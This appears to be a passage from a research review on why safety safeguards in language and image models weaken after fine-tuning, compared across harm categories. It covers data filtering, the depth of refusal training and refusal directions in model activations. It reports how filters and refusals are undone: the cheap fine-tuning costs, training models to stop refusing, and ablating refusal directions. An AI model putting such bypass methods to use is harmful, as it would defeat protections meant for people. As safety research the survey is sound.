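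Glarou and Jaggi also tried to suppress medical knowledge actively. After every fifty ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. This fits poorly with the prevalence hypothesis, because the suppressed model was more resistant than the filtered one despite having processed more medical text. How training uses the material seems to matter as well as the amount.

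### The price of the missing material

Filtering can be cheap to undo for someone who already has the missing data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the largest model's performance for at most about $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who had suitable data.

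The effect was also very uneven within the filtered category. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, one virus family accounted for about 78% of the lost ability to predict sequences. The unfiltered models had performed best on that family. Filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, so equally thorough filters may differ greatly in how much they help.

O'Brien and colleagues expect data, not computing, to be the main obstacle for anyone trying to undo a biology filter. The documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This obstacle varies greatly between harm categories, because expert writing on dangerous biology is scarce while sexual material is easy to find. Filtering could therefore remove both subjects equally well and still be easier to undo for sexual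 material.

### Where filtering did little

Filtering has been much less successful against toxic text and compliance with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for safety and pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of them. All the models then received the same safety training. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model pretrained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model pretrained on unfiltered pages.

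The prevalence hypothesis predicts the opposite. The five-point rise may be chance, since it is no larger than the typical spread Cao and colleagues found between runs with different random seeds. Even so, there is no sign that removing the unsafe pages protected the refusals.

Adding material worked better. Maini and colleagues rewrote moderately unsafe pages to explain the subject and its dangers, which lowered compliance to 33.6%. Dialogues in which an assistant refused requests based on the worst pages lowered it to 25.1%, and educational texts about why such behaviour is wrong lowered it to 20.0%. The refusal dialogues covered subjects including fraud and sexual content, but the researchers do not report results by category. They conclude that a model needs some exposure to harmful subjects to learn how to respond to them.

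Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, came to a similar view by varying the share of toxic text in the training data of models with about a billion weights. More toxic text made the pretrained models more toxic. It also gave toxicity a more distinct representation inside them, which made it easier to suppress afterwards without damaging other abilities. One of the methods they used to suppress it shifts the model's internal states while it writes. They tested how easily a safeguard could be added, but not how well it would survive fine-tuning.

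O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one filtered and one unfiltered, on harmful answers. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant. It was also considerably more likely to comply when the prompt contained examples of harmful answers.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of weak result for gpt-oss, an OpenAI open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. The paper reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the model's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After both models were trained further to stop them from refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability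 would predict.

This comparison is weak evidence about the effects of thorough filtering. If a model's score rose by ten points with every tenfold increase in relevant text, halving the text would lower the score by only three points, which could easily go unnoticed when comparing two different models. The comparison does suggest that moderate differences in prevalence have little effect on ability, and the differences between harm categories in filtered web data such as FineWeb are also moderate.

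### Knowledge and propensity

Casper and colleagues list the uneven success of filtering across harm categories as an open problem. They read the evidence as showing that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can create durable safeguards, but that filtering for simpler propensities, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, or for niche scientific topics does not. They leave open what happens when a harmful ability is closely tied to a useful one, such as attacking computer systems and defending them.

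O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a model that isn't trained on them cannot reconstruct it. A propensity such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge, they argue, so a model can piece it together from ordinary text. The two papers share several authors, so their agreement is not independent support.

The studies behind this contrast also used different tests. The biology experiment counted correct answers from models without safety training, while the toxicity experiments measured the behavior of safety-trained models. A model that willingly gave useless answers about dangerous biology would pass the first test but might fail a test of whether it complies with harmful requests. Some of the apparent difference between categories could therefore come from the tests. To find out, researchers would have to filter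 several categories from the same data and measure both knowledge and compliance for each.

Sexual text is a good test of the contrast because it requires little specialist knowledge. An erotic scene has no correct answer, and its elements also appear in novels, health advice and news reports. If the contrast holds, filtering pornography out of a language model's training data should make the model less likely to write such scenes, and probably worse at it, but still able to. It would mostly lack style and vocabulary, which models relearned quickly in the experiments with medical papers. Filtering would then be a weaker safeguard against sexual text than against dangerous biology.

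The experiments on medicine suggest one advantage for sexual text, though. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more of the others. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That doesn't work for toxicity, since toxic sentences consist largely of words that also appear in harmless ones.

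Explicit pornography has its own vocabulary, so in this respect it resembles medicine more than toxicity. Milder sexual writing and fraud do not have a distinct vocabulary. But the benefit depended on the filtering method. The model whose training data excluded whole medical documents learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Developers who remove sexual text usually remove pages or websites, so they may not gain this benefit.

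None of these experiments removed only sexual text, so we can only predict whether it behaves like medicine or like toxicity. A direct test would take two language models whose pretraining data differed only in sexual text, give both the same safety training until they refused equally often, and then fine-tune both on the same harmless data.

### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Filtering might work better for sexual images than for sexual text. An image model has to learn from pictures what a naked body looks like, whereas a language model can describe one in words it has learned from novels.

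In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in how people use Stable Diffusion. They were mainly concerned with sexual imagery of people who had not consented to it, and they used sexual content in general as a proxy. They counted search results on Civitai, a website where people share pictures and fine-tuned models. The first column of figures adds up the results for three search terms. The last column gives the ratio of fine-tuned models tagged as sexual to those without the tag.

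| Generation | Sexual images in the training data | Search results | Models tagged as sexual | Ratio to other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | Little filtering | 179,345 or more | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x (2022) | Filtered with LAION's detector | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL (2023) | Not reported | 300,000 or more | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The site displays at most 100,000 results per search, so the largest figures are minimums and cannot show whether SDXL or the first generation has more sexual content. Even with that limit, the displayed count of models tagged as sexual fell by a factor of 199 from the first generation to the second.

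Most of that drop reflects how unpopular the second generation was overall. The ratios imply that the first generation had about 75,700 fine-tuned models without the sexual tag and the second about 930, a decline by a factor of 81. Only the remaining factor of about 2.4 is specific to sexual content. Sexual models made up about 33% of all fine-tuned models in the first generation, 17% in the second and 41% for SDXL.

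This correction may go too far, because the filtering could itself have made the second generation unpopular. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that people had "abandoned" it because it could not produce such content. Another user complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists, which a filter for adult content would not obviously explain. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in architecture or in the community's preferences may have contributed. The effect of filtering on use is probably between a factor of 2.4 and a factor of 199.

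SDXL is weaker evidence than it seems because its technical report does not describe how the developers treated sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues infer, partly from the rise in sexual use, that the company went back to training on these images, so that rise can't also serve as evidence that unfiltered data caused it.

Low use does not prove that a model cannot produce the filtered content, either. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion v2.1 still produced nudity on a standard set of prompts, which agrees with Gong and colleagues' counts. The filtered model may have drawn bodies too poorly to satisfy people who wanted sexual images, but with enough bare skin to trigger a detector.

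People who disliked the second generation could also still use the first. If retraining the filtered model was more trouble than using the old one, that would be enough to explain why so few of them did it. Many more people might have tried if every available model had been filtered.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) ran controlled tests of what a determined person could do. They conclude that even perfect filtering offers limited protection for models that people can only use through a company's service, and none for open-weight models. This is compatible with the figures from Civitai, since filtering may deter many casual users while failing to stop anyone willing to fine-tune. Kamachee and colleagues argue for filtering on similar grounds, because they expect even modest obstacles to reduce the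 total amount of abuse.

### A video model whose developer reported filtering

The video model Wan 2.1 shows that a developer's report of filtering does not guarantee low sexual use. Alibaba, which developed the model, says in one sentence of its technical report that it scored all training data for sexual and other inappropriate content and filtered the data accordingly. Alibaba does not say what threshold it used or how much it removed, and it did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details.

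They compared ten families of open-weight video models. The Wan family, including later versions, accounted for 62% of the search results for sexual models on Civitai and an archive of its content, and 41% of the results for other models. On Reddit, the figures were 40% and 16%. Among videos on Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual ones and 91% of the others. By that measure, people used Wan for sexual videos mainly because they used it for almost all videos.

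Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the filter does not appear to have been a strong safeguard. The filter may have been lenient, or users may have restored the missing ability by fine-tuning. Wan may also have been so much better than its rivals that users found it worth retraining, unlike the second generation of Stable Diffusion. Counts of search results cannot show whether the filter was lenient or users undid it, but tests of the original model, before anyone had modified it, could.

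### How demand affects what people see

Counts of shared models and pictures depend on how many people try to produce a kind of material as well as on how easily a model gives way:

visible cases = number of attempts × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose 10,000 people try to restore sexual content in a model and 30% succeed, while 100 people try to restore help with malware and 60% succeed. An observer would find 3,000 versions of the model that produce sexual content and 60 that help with malware. The safeguard on sexual content would seem to fail fifty times as often, although each attempt to restore that content was half as likely to succeed.

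Demand for sexual content is high among people who fine-tune image models. Based on the ratios from Civitai, about two in five fine-tuned versions of SDXL carry the sexual tag. No other harm category seems likely to be nearly as common, but Kamachee and colleagues did not count any others, so the size of the difference is unknown. Civitai also attracts people who want sexual content, and its figures do not measure demand among users of chat models.

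High demand for a category of content can also make its safeguard easier to bypass, even though the safeguard is just as hard to remove from the original model. Once one person has fine-tuned a model to remove the safeguard and shared the result, thousands of others can use it without doing any training. A category that few people care about has no ready-made versions, so each person has to start from the original model.

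This may be another reason people often claim that training removes safeguards against sexual content first. Laboratory comparisons avoid the problem because researchers decide how often to test each category.

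## How much safety training each category receives, and of what kind

Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that some safeguards might weaken sooner because developers had given those categories less safety training. "Less" could mean that the model saw fewer examples of refusals in the category, or that the training changed only the start of an answer. It could also mean that the rule behind the examples had exceptions, so the model learned to refuse some requests and answer others that look much the same. A category can have less training in one of these senses but not in another, such as when it has few examples but the strictest rule.

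### Examples per category

The simplest test would compare the number of training examples in each category with how well its safeguard lasts. Outsiders can't do this for most chat models because the developers have not made their safety training public, as Hsiung, Pang and colleagues point out in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025). OpenAI gives some shares by category in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes a method it used for GPT-5, but these appear to describe the prompts it used for testing rather than its training data. Of the safety-related prompts, 67.1% concerned illicit activity, from cybercrime to biological weapons, and 9.4% concerned harmful sexual content.

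Open datasets are easier to count. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) breaks down the training part of *BeaverTails* (2023), a public collection of questions and answers with labels for fourteen kinds of harm. These are some of the counts:

| Kind of harm | Examples |
|---|---|
| Violence and incitement | 79,544 |
| Financial crime, property crime and theft | 28,769 |
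| Hate speech and offensive language | 27,127 |
| Privacy violation | 14,774 |
| Sexually explicit and adult content | 6,876 |
| Self-harm | 2,024 |
| Child abuse | 1,664 |

The counts overlap because an example can have several labels. They also measure harmful answers rather than refusals. The labels apply to a question and its answer together, so a question about theft with a harmless answer is among the 134,185 examples marked safe.

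In chat models, the safeguard against fraud is among those that weaken most, unlike the one against adult content. This is weak evidence against the idea that the number of examples determines how long a safeguard lasts. If that idea were right, a model trained on this collection should lose its safeguards against child abuse and self-harm first, and keep the one against financial crime much longer than the one against adult content. The evidence is weak because the chat models were probably trained on other data.

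Other collections have very different proportions. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) found that about 49% of the prompts in open safety datasets for image models concerned sexual content, and no other harmful category exceeded 7.72%. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) drew on a large set of real chatbot conversations, where the harmful requests were heavily concentrated in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. Although it capped each category, the 68 requests it took from these conversations included 15 for sexual content and none about non-violent crimes, the category that covers fraud. A developer who collects safety data from users' conversations might therefore train on many requests for sexual content and few about fraud. Starting from a list of crimes might reverse that balance.

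Some dataset developers deliberately balance the categories. *STAR-1* (2025) sorted 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources into eight categories, then cut them to about a thousand while preserving the variety of categories, for an average of about 125 examples per category.

### What more examples achieve

Hsiung and colleagues varied the amount of safety data directly. They trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations, mixed with different numbers of safe answers to *BeaverTails* prompts. Then they fine-tuned each version on one of two harmless datasets, and a classifier judged its answers to the harmful requests of Qi and colleagues. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, using randomly chosen safety examples in the two middle rows:

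| Safety examples | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| About 7,700 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

Models trained on more safety data were safer after fine-tuning, but mainly because they started out safer. Fine-tuning on general instructions raised the share of unsafe answers by 34.7 percentage points in both the model trained on 1,000 safety examples and the one trained on 5,000, and it erased the entire benefit of the 1,000 examples. The odds of an unsafe answer rose more in models with more safety training, by a factor of about 5 with 1,000 examples, 10 with 5,000 and 14 with the full set.

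These results partly conflict with the elasticity experiments, in which models with more safety training lost its effects faster and ended up less safe than the others. The later training in those experiments used unsafe answers, which may explain the difference.

If the same holds within a single model, a category with five times as many safety examples as another should have a lower rate of harmful answers both before and after fine-tuning, but the increase from fine-tuning won't necessarily be smaller. However, Hsiung and colleagues varied the total amount of safety data, not the amount per category. The number of examples in any one category would matter less if a model that learns to refuse requests about theft also becomes more likely to refuse requests about fraud or drugs, which may happen.

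### How far into an answer the training reaches

Models trained on the same number of refusals can still differ in how much of an answer the training changed. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training at the time mostly changed the first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Since the pretrained model could already continue a refusal, safety training only had to teach it to start with one.

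To find out where training had changed the model, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained versions at each position k in an answer:

D_KL(k) = Σ p_safe(v) × ln [p_safe(v) / p_pre(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v. The probabilities p_safe and p_pre are the ones the two versions assign to v, given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer. If both versions assign the same probability to every token, the divergence is zero.

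Suppose the first word of the answer can be only one of two, one that refuses and one that complies. The safety-trained version gives the refusing word a probability of 0.99, and the pretrained version gives it 0.10. The divergence is then 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90), or about 2.2. If the safety-trained version gives a later word a probability of 0.6 and the pretrained version gives it 0.5, again with only one alternative word, the divergence is about 0.02, roughly a hundredth as much.

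Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the token predictions of safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with those of their pretrained versions on harmful answers to 330 requests. For both models, the predictions diverged far more at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the rest much as the pretrained one did.

They attribute this partly to the training examples. People who write refusals put the refusal first, so the model never sees an answer that begins harmfully and then stops. The next stage of training rewards or penalises answers the model writes itself. A model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful beginning, so it isn't penalised for failing to recover from one.

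Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. A model turns a score for each token into a probability. If the desired token has probability p, the training loss pushes its score up with a strength of 1 − p. For an opening word of a refusal with a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. Later in the refusal, where the pretrained model might already give the right word a probability of 0.95, it is only 0.05. More generally, they prove that if every later token has a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the model's predictions at those positions is smaller than

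C × √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores. With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.14C. But in the two Llama models they tested, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and apparently reached only about 0.5. At that level the limit is C, which excludes nothing, so the theorem describes an idealised version of what happens in real text.

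*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes as a further cause that the weights that shape the opening words receive a training signal from many positions at once, because every later word depends on the opening.

If the safeguard is mostly in the first words of a response, protecting those words during fine-tuning should preserve it. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this with a modified loss that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 23.4% of requests after ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, and to 3.2% with the modified loss. For a dataset of database queries, the figures were 15.4% and 3.2%. The model learned both tasks almost as well as before. Gemma lost very little safety on these datasets even without the protection, so the evidence comes mainly from Llama.

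Newer training can affect later parts of an answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to consider safety while they reason in writing, before they answer. The trained model's divergence from the original stayed high throughout the reasoning and final answer on safety-related prompts, but low on general prompts. High divergence shows that training changed the later words, but not that the change would survive fine-tuning.

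This explains differences between categories only if the depth of safety training also differs between them. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of that. The 2024 curves average over eleven categories, though the same 330 answers could be used to plot a separate curve for each.

If Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of 330 answers with one of two stock phrases, only about 13 answers began differently. Even if all 13 belonged to one category, more than half of that category's thirty answers would still have opened with a stock phrase. The openings were therefore almost uniform across categories, yet fine-tuning weakened this model's safeguards more in some categories than in others. The probabilities behind the openings may still have differed, because a model that usually writes its most likely word will write "I" whether the probability of that word is 0.99 or 0.60. At 0.60, a much smaller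 change would turn the refusal into compliance.

### Stock phrases and reasons

The refusals used in safety training can also differ in content. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split refusals into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained several pretrained models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples that contained the stock sentence, the explanation or both.

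The version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on both stock sentences and explanations complied with 2% of the harmful requests on each of two tests. On two other tests, it answered only 39% and 41% of harmless requests that looked dangerous. The version trained on explanations alone answered 71% and 60% of the harmless requests and complied with 2% and 6% of the harmful ones. Explanations that named the specific act raised the share of harmless requests answered to 80% and 72%. Kim and Kim conclude that stock sentences make a model rely on surface cues, such as the word "shoot" in a question about photography.

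This could affect categories differently. A model could refuse most explicit sexual requests based on their vocabulary, but to refuse a request for a fraudulent letter it would have to recognise the letter's purpose. The experiment did not test whether refusals based on vocabulary last longer under fine-tuning.

### Rules with exceptions

Company rules often permit sexual content about adults in some contexts, such as fiction or health education, but forbid sexual content involving minors in every context. Category labels can reflect this difference. OpenAI's "Erotic" category covers only harmful sexual content, which implies that some sexual content falls outside it.

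A rule with exceptions gives the model mixed signals when it can't reliably tell the exceptions apart. Suppose that 100 training requests look alike to the model, and that the examples refuse 70 of them and answer 30. If q is the model's probability of refusing, the loss on these examples is

−70 × ln q − 30 × ln(1 − q)

If 70 of 100 training examples refuse a type of request and 30 answer it, the loss is smallest when the model's probability of refusing, q, is 0.7, so even perfect training leaves the model answering 30% of such requests. If all 100 examples refuse, the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, so further training can keep making refusal more likely.

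If fine-tuning divided the odds of refusal by the same factor in both cases, the 70% rate would fall by far more percentage points than a rate close to 100%. A firm rule can therefore give a safeguard extra margin against fine-tuning, which a test of thirty requests beforehand would hardly reveal.

The mixed signal in this example comes from how often the training data include answers to similar-looking requests, not from whether the written rule has exceptions. No company permits fraud, but a model has to answer many requests to write invoices, donation appeals and bank letters. Requests for help with hacking similarly resemble requests about computer security. In OpenAI's tests, most of the prompts with unclear intent belonged to the illicit category. The mixed-signal argument therefore predicts weak safeguards for fraud and malware as well as for adult content, and the evidence from chat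 models supports this prediction better for fraud and malware.

The strength of the penalty can also vary. The OpenAI method penalises a forbidden answer in proportion to its severity and rewards partial or indirect help, instead of treating every case as a choice between refusing and complying. In a simplified version, a useful, permitted answer scores 1 point, a forbidden one loses s points, and a refusal scores 0. Answering then has a better expected score than refusing whenever the chance of breaking the rule is below 1/(1 + s). This threshold is 50% for a mild violation with s = 1 and 10% for a serious one with s = 9. Even before any fine-tuning, a model trained this way should be more willing to risk breaking the rules with a mildly explicit scene than with instructions for a weapon, but its failures may be less harmful. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers about biology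 as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the earlier model o3.

### Refusals before any further training

*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) compared how strongly models react to different categories of harm. It asked 18 models that accept images to describe pictures containing harmful instructions as text, with 100 instructions in each of 12 categories. Child sexual exploitation and self-harm drew the strongest refusals in nearly every model family. Weapons, violent crimes and sex-related crimes drew fewer refusals than those two but more than most categories. The paper does not list sexual content, which it defines as erotica, among the categories that raised refusals most.

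The contrast between child exploitation and erotica fits the difference in their rules. Self-harm fits less well, because a model may discuss it at length with someone who needs support. The seriousness of the subject may therefore matter more than whether the rule has exceptions.

The test measures caution rather than obedience to a rule, since describing a picture is different from doing what the text in it demands. Its refusal rate also includes answers that describe the picture but add a warning. In the GPT-5 family, the refusal rate averaged about 9.5%, and 7.9% of answers were descriptions with a warning, so most of these "refusals" were warnings. Many of the family's self-harm refusals were probably warnings too. The refusal rate was 25% for self-harm and 7% for child exploitation.

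Models differed even more. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the harmful pictures, while its GPT-5 refused only 2.8%. A category's starting level therefore depends heavily on how the developer trained a particular model, which may help explain why categories weaken in a different order in different models.

### When safety data resemble later training

A safeguard may also depend on how closely the safety data resemble whatever the model learns next. To test this, Hsiung and colleagues built three safety sets for each fine-tuning dataset, one from the safety examples most similar to it, one from the least similar and one at random. They measured similarity using the internal state of a model without safety training, recorded at the last token of each example's answer.

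They made eight such comparisons for harmless fine-tuning, using two sizes of Llama-2, two datasets and either 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. In all eight, the model with the least similar safety data was safer than the one with the most similar data, by an average of about 6 percentage points. The gap was largest for Llama-2-13B after training on dialogue summaries, when it gave unsafe answers 80.3% of the time with similar safety data and 70.0% with dissimilar data.

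The effect is less clear than it appears from these figures. In Llama-2-13B, the models with dissimilar safety data were already safer before fine-tuning, by about 6 points with 5,000 examples, so much of the largest gap may not come from durability. Randomly chosen examples should have given results between the other two, but they gave the worst result in three of the eight comparisons. Hsiung and colleagues describe the advantage of dissimilar data as consistent, but dissimilar data did worse in one comparison where the later training was harmful. Small gaps may also depend on chance in training. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that shuffling the fine-tuning data with different random seeds could make an apparently durable safeguard fail.

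Still, a plausible reason for the effect is that fine-tuning changes a model's answers most for requests like those in the fine-tuning data. If safety training taught a model to refuse a request that resembles a harmless one, learning to answer the harmless request may also weaken the refusal.

Applied to harm categories, this predicts that training on general instructions, which include stories, letters, persuasive essays and everyday advice, should weaken refusals most for adult fiction, fraudulent letters, political campaigning and financial advice. It should weaken them least for subjects that ordinary instructions rarely cover, such as chemical weapons. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction. The early weakening of refusals for fraud and political campaigning fits it. The results for adult content and financial advice fit less well, because neither category was among those that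 weakened most in the first experiments on chat models.

The evidence also does not fully support the prediction. Hsiung and colleagues measured similarity at the end of the answer, so their measure may reflect the form of a refusal as much as the subject of the request. A long refusal with a list of suggestions could resemble an ordinary helpful answer, whatever the request was about.

Fine-tuning separate copies of the same model on harmless stories, business letters and computer code could test the prediction. If it is right, stories should most weaken refusals of adult fiction, letters should most weaken refusals of fraud, and code should most weaken refusals of malware. If the same categories weakened first in every copy, similarity to the later training data could not be the main cause.

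## Whether refusal is shared across categories inside the model

If a single internal mechanism produced every refusal, damaging it should weaken refusals of fraud, malware and sexual content together. If categories also have mechanisms of their own, the safeguard for one can fail while others hold. Differences between categories might then come partly from how a model represents refusal, and not only from how much pretraining data and safety training each category received.

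Some researchers edit a model's internal states or weights and observe which refusals change. This shows what the edited part can do, but the researchers choose that part, and ordinary training might never affect it. Others fine-tune a model and look for what changed inside. Those experiments are closer to what happens in practice, but the main ones do not compare harm categories.

### Directions and residuals

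Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the list has 3,584 numbers, which together mark a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. Moving the point in a given direction changes many of the numbers at once, in fixed proportions. Researchers find the direction that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones by averaging the activations for many requests of each kind, then subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one.

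In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested thirteen chat models and concluded that a single direction in each model's activations controls refusal. Suppressing it made the models far less likely to refuse 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But they treated all harmful requests as one group, and an overall refusal rate can't show whether refusal was harder to remove in some categories than in others.

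A category's own direction comes from the same subtraction, using only requests from that category. Suppose that activations consisted of just two numbers, which averaged (6, 5) for sexual requests and (2, 2) for similar but harmless ones. The category's direction is the difference, v = (4, 3). Suppose also that the difference over all categories points along the first axis, so that the general direction is g = (1, 0). The category's direction then splits into two parts:

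shared part = (v · g) g = (4, 0)

residual = v − (v · g) g = (0, 3)

The dot product v · g multiplies the matching numbers in v and g and adds the results, which gives 4 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 4. The residual is at right angles to the general direction and contains whatever is specific to the category.

If the direction for fraud were (4, 1), fraud would have the same shared part as sexual content but a residual of 1 instead of 3. Whether this matters depends on what triggers refusal. If the model refuses whenever the shared part is above 3.5, fine-tuning that halves the shared part ends both refusals. But if it refuses whenever the lengths of the two parts sum to more than 3.5, the same damage lowers the total from 7 to 5 for sexual content and from 5 to 3 for fraud. The model then helps with fraud but still refuses the sexual request, even though fine-tuning damaged only the part they share.

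Measurements of real models disagree about how large the residuals are. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) fitted separate classifiers for many narrow kinds of harm and found that the classifiers' directions were almost parallel. In all but one layer of their main model, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation. If the remaining 5% of the squared length were spread evenly across the kinds of harm, each would still have a residual about 22% (the square root of 0.05) as long as its whole direction.

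*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found much wider angles between refusal directions. Among eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions were roughly 53 to 66 degrees apart. But only some of these kinds concerned harm. Others were refusals of incomplete questions or of tasks the model can't perform, and the safety refusals were more similar to one another than to these.

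Although the eleven directions were at wide angles to each other, pushing the activations far enough along almost any of them made models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. Joad and colleagues conclude that all of them work like a single control knob. The result is good evidence that each direction can trigger refusal, but once a model refuses almost every request, it is hard to tell whether one direction has a stronger effect than another.

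### What the residuals can do

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tested the residuals by themselves in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of eleven categories, they wrote 100 pairs of requests that were similar in topic and form, one harmful and one harmless, such as a pornographic screenplay and a romantic one. They calculated a direction for each category and a general direction from a mixture of all eleven, then subtracted the shared part as in the example above.

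They then added each residual to the activations for 100 harmless requests and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. If a residual reflected only the topic, the answer should have stayed "no". In all three models, the residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence changed the answer most often. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. The other five, for malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice, had little or no effect. The categories ranked in almost the same order in every model, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order.

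Some residuals also made the models refuse harmless requests, but the order of categories varied more between models, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. The residual for adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but only the fifth most in Llama. Residuals that made a model judge more requests harmful did not always make it refuse more. In Qwen, the residual for hate raised the share of requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but led the model to refuse only 1% of requests. The residual for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points and led the model to refuse 7.1%.

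*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also compared four models and found that refusal depended on a signal for harm in two of them and on broader moral content in a third. The evidence for the fourth was unclear. Two models with the same list of prohibited subjects may therefore refuse for different internal reasons, which could be part of why their safeguards weaken in different orders.

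Park and colleagues use the same eleven categories as the first fine-tuning experiments by Qi and colleagues. In those experiments, safeguards weakened most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. All four are among the five categories whose residuals had little or no effect. Five categories picked at random would include all four with a probability of (5 × 4 × 3 × 2) / (11 × 10 × 9 × 8), or about 1.5%. This overlap suggests that categories with a strong harm signal of their own keep some protection when the shared signal weakens, as sexual content did in the two-number example.

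The match is suggestive, but it comes from comparing two finished studies, so the 1.5% figure understates how easily such a match could be found by chance. Financial advice also had a weak residual, yet it was not among the categories that weakened most. The experiment added residuals to harmless requests, which shows that they can cause refusal but not that a model relies on them to refuse harmful requests.

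The two parts may not stay separate across layers. Each residual is at right angles to the general direction in the layer where researchers add it, but most residuals moved the activations in later layers towards that direction. A category's own signal may therefore work largely by strengthening the shared signal, and damage to later layers could weaken both.

### How editing one category affects others

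*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) compares five categories of refusal: harmful content, copyright, explicit sexual content, deception, and other policy violations. It represents each category as a plane defined by two directions, because one direction captured too little of what was specific to the category. It measures the overlap between two planes as the average squared cosine of the angles between them, which is 0 for planes at right angles and 1 for identical planes.

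At first the planes overlapped heavily, because each contained the general difference between refusing and complying. After the researchers subtracted that difference, a substantial overlap remained. They then removed one category's plane from the activations and measured how the following margin changed in every category:

margin = log p(refuse) − log p(comply)

A change of 4.06 in the margin multiplies or divides the odds of refusing by about 58. The table gives the remaining overlap and the average size of the change.

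| Model | Remaining overlap | Change in the edited category | Average change in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.667 | 4.06 | 3.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.332 | 3.11 | 2.99 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.266 | 5.03 | 4.73 |

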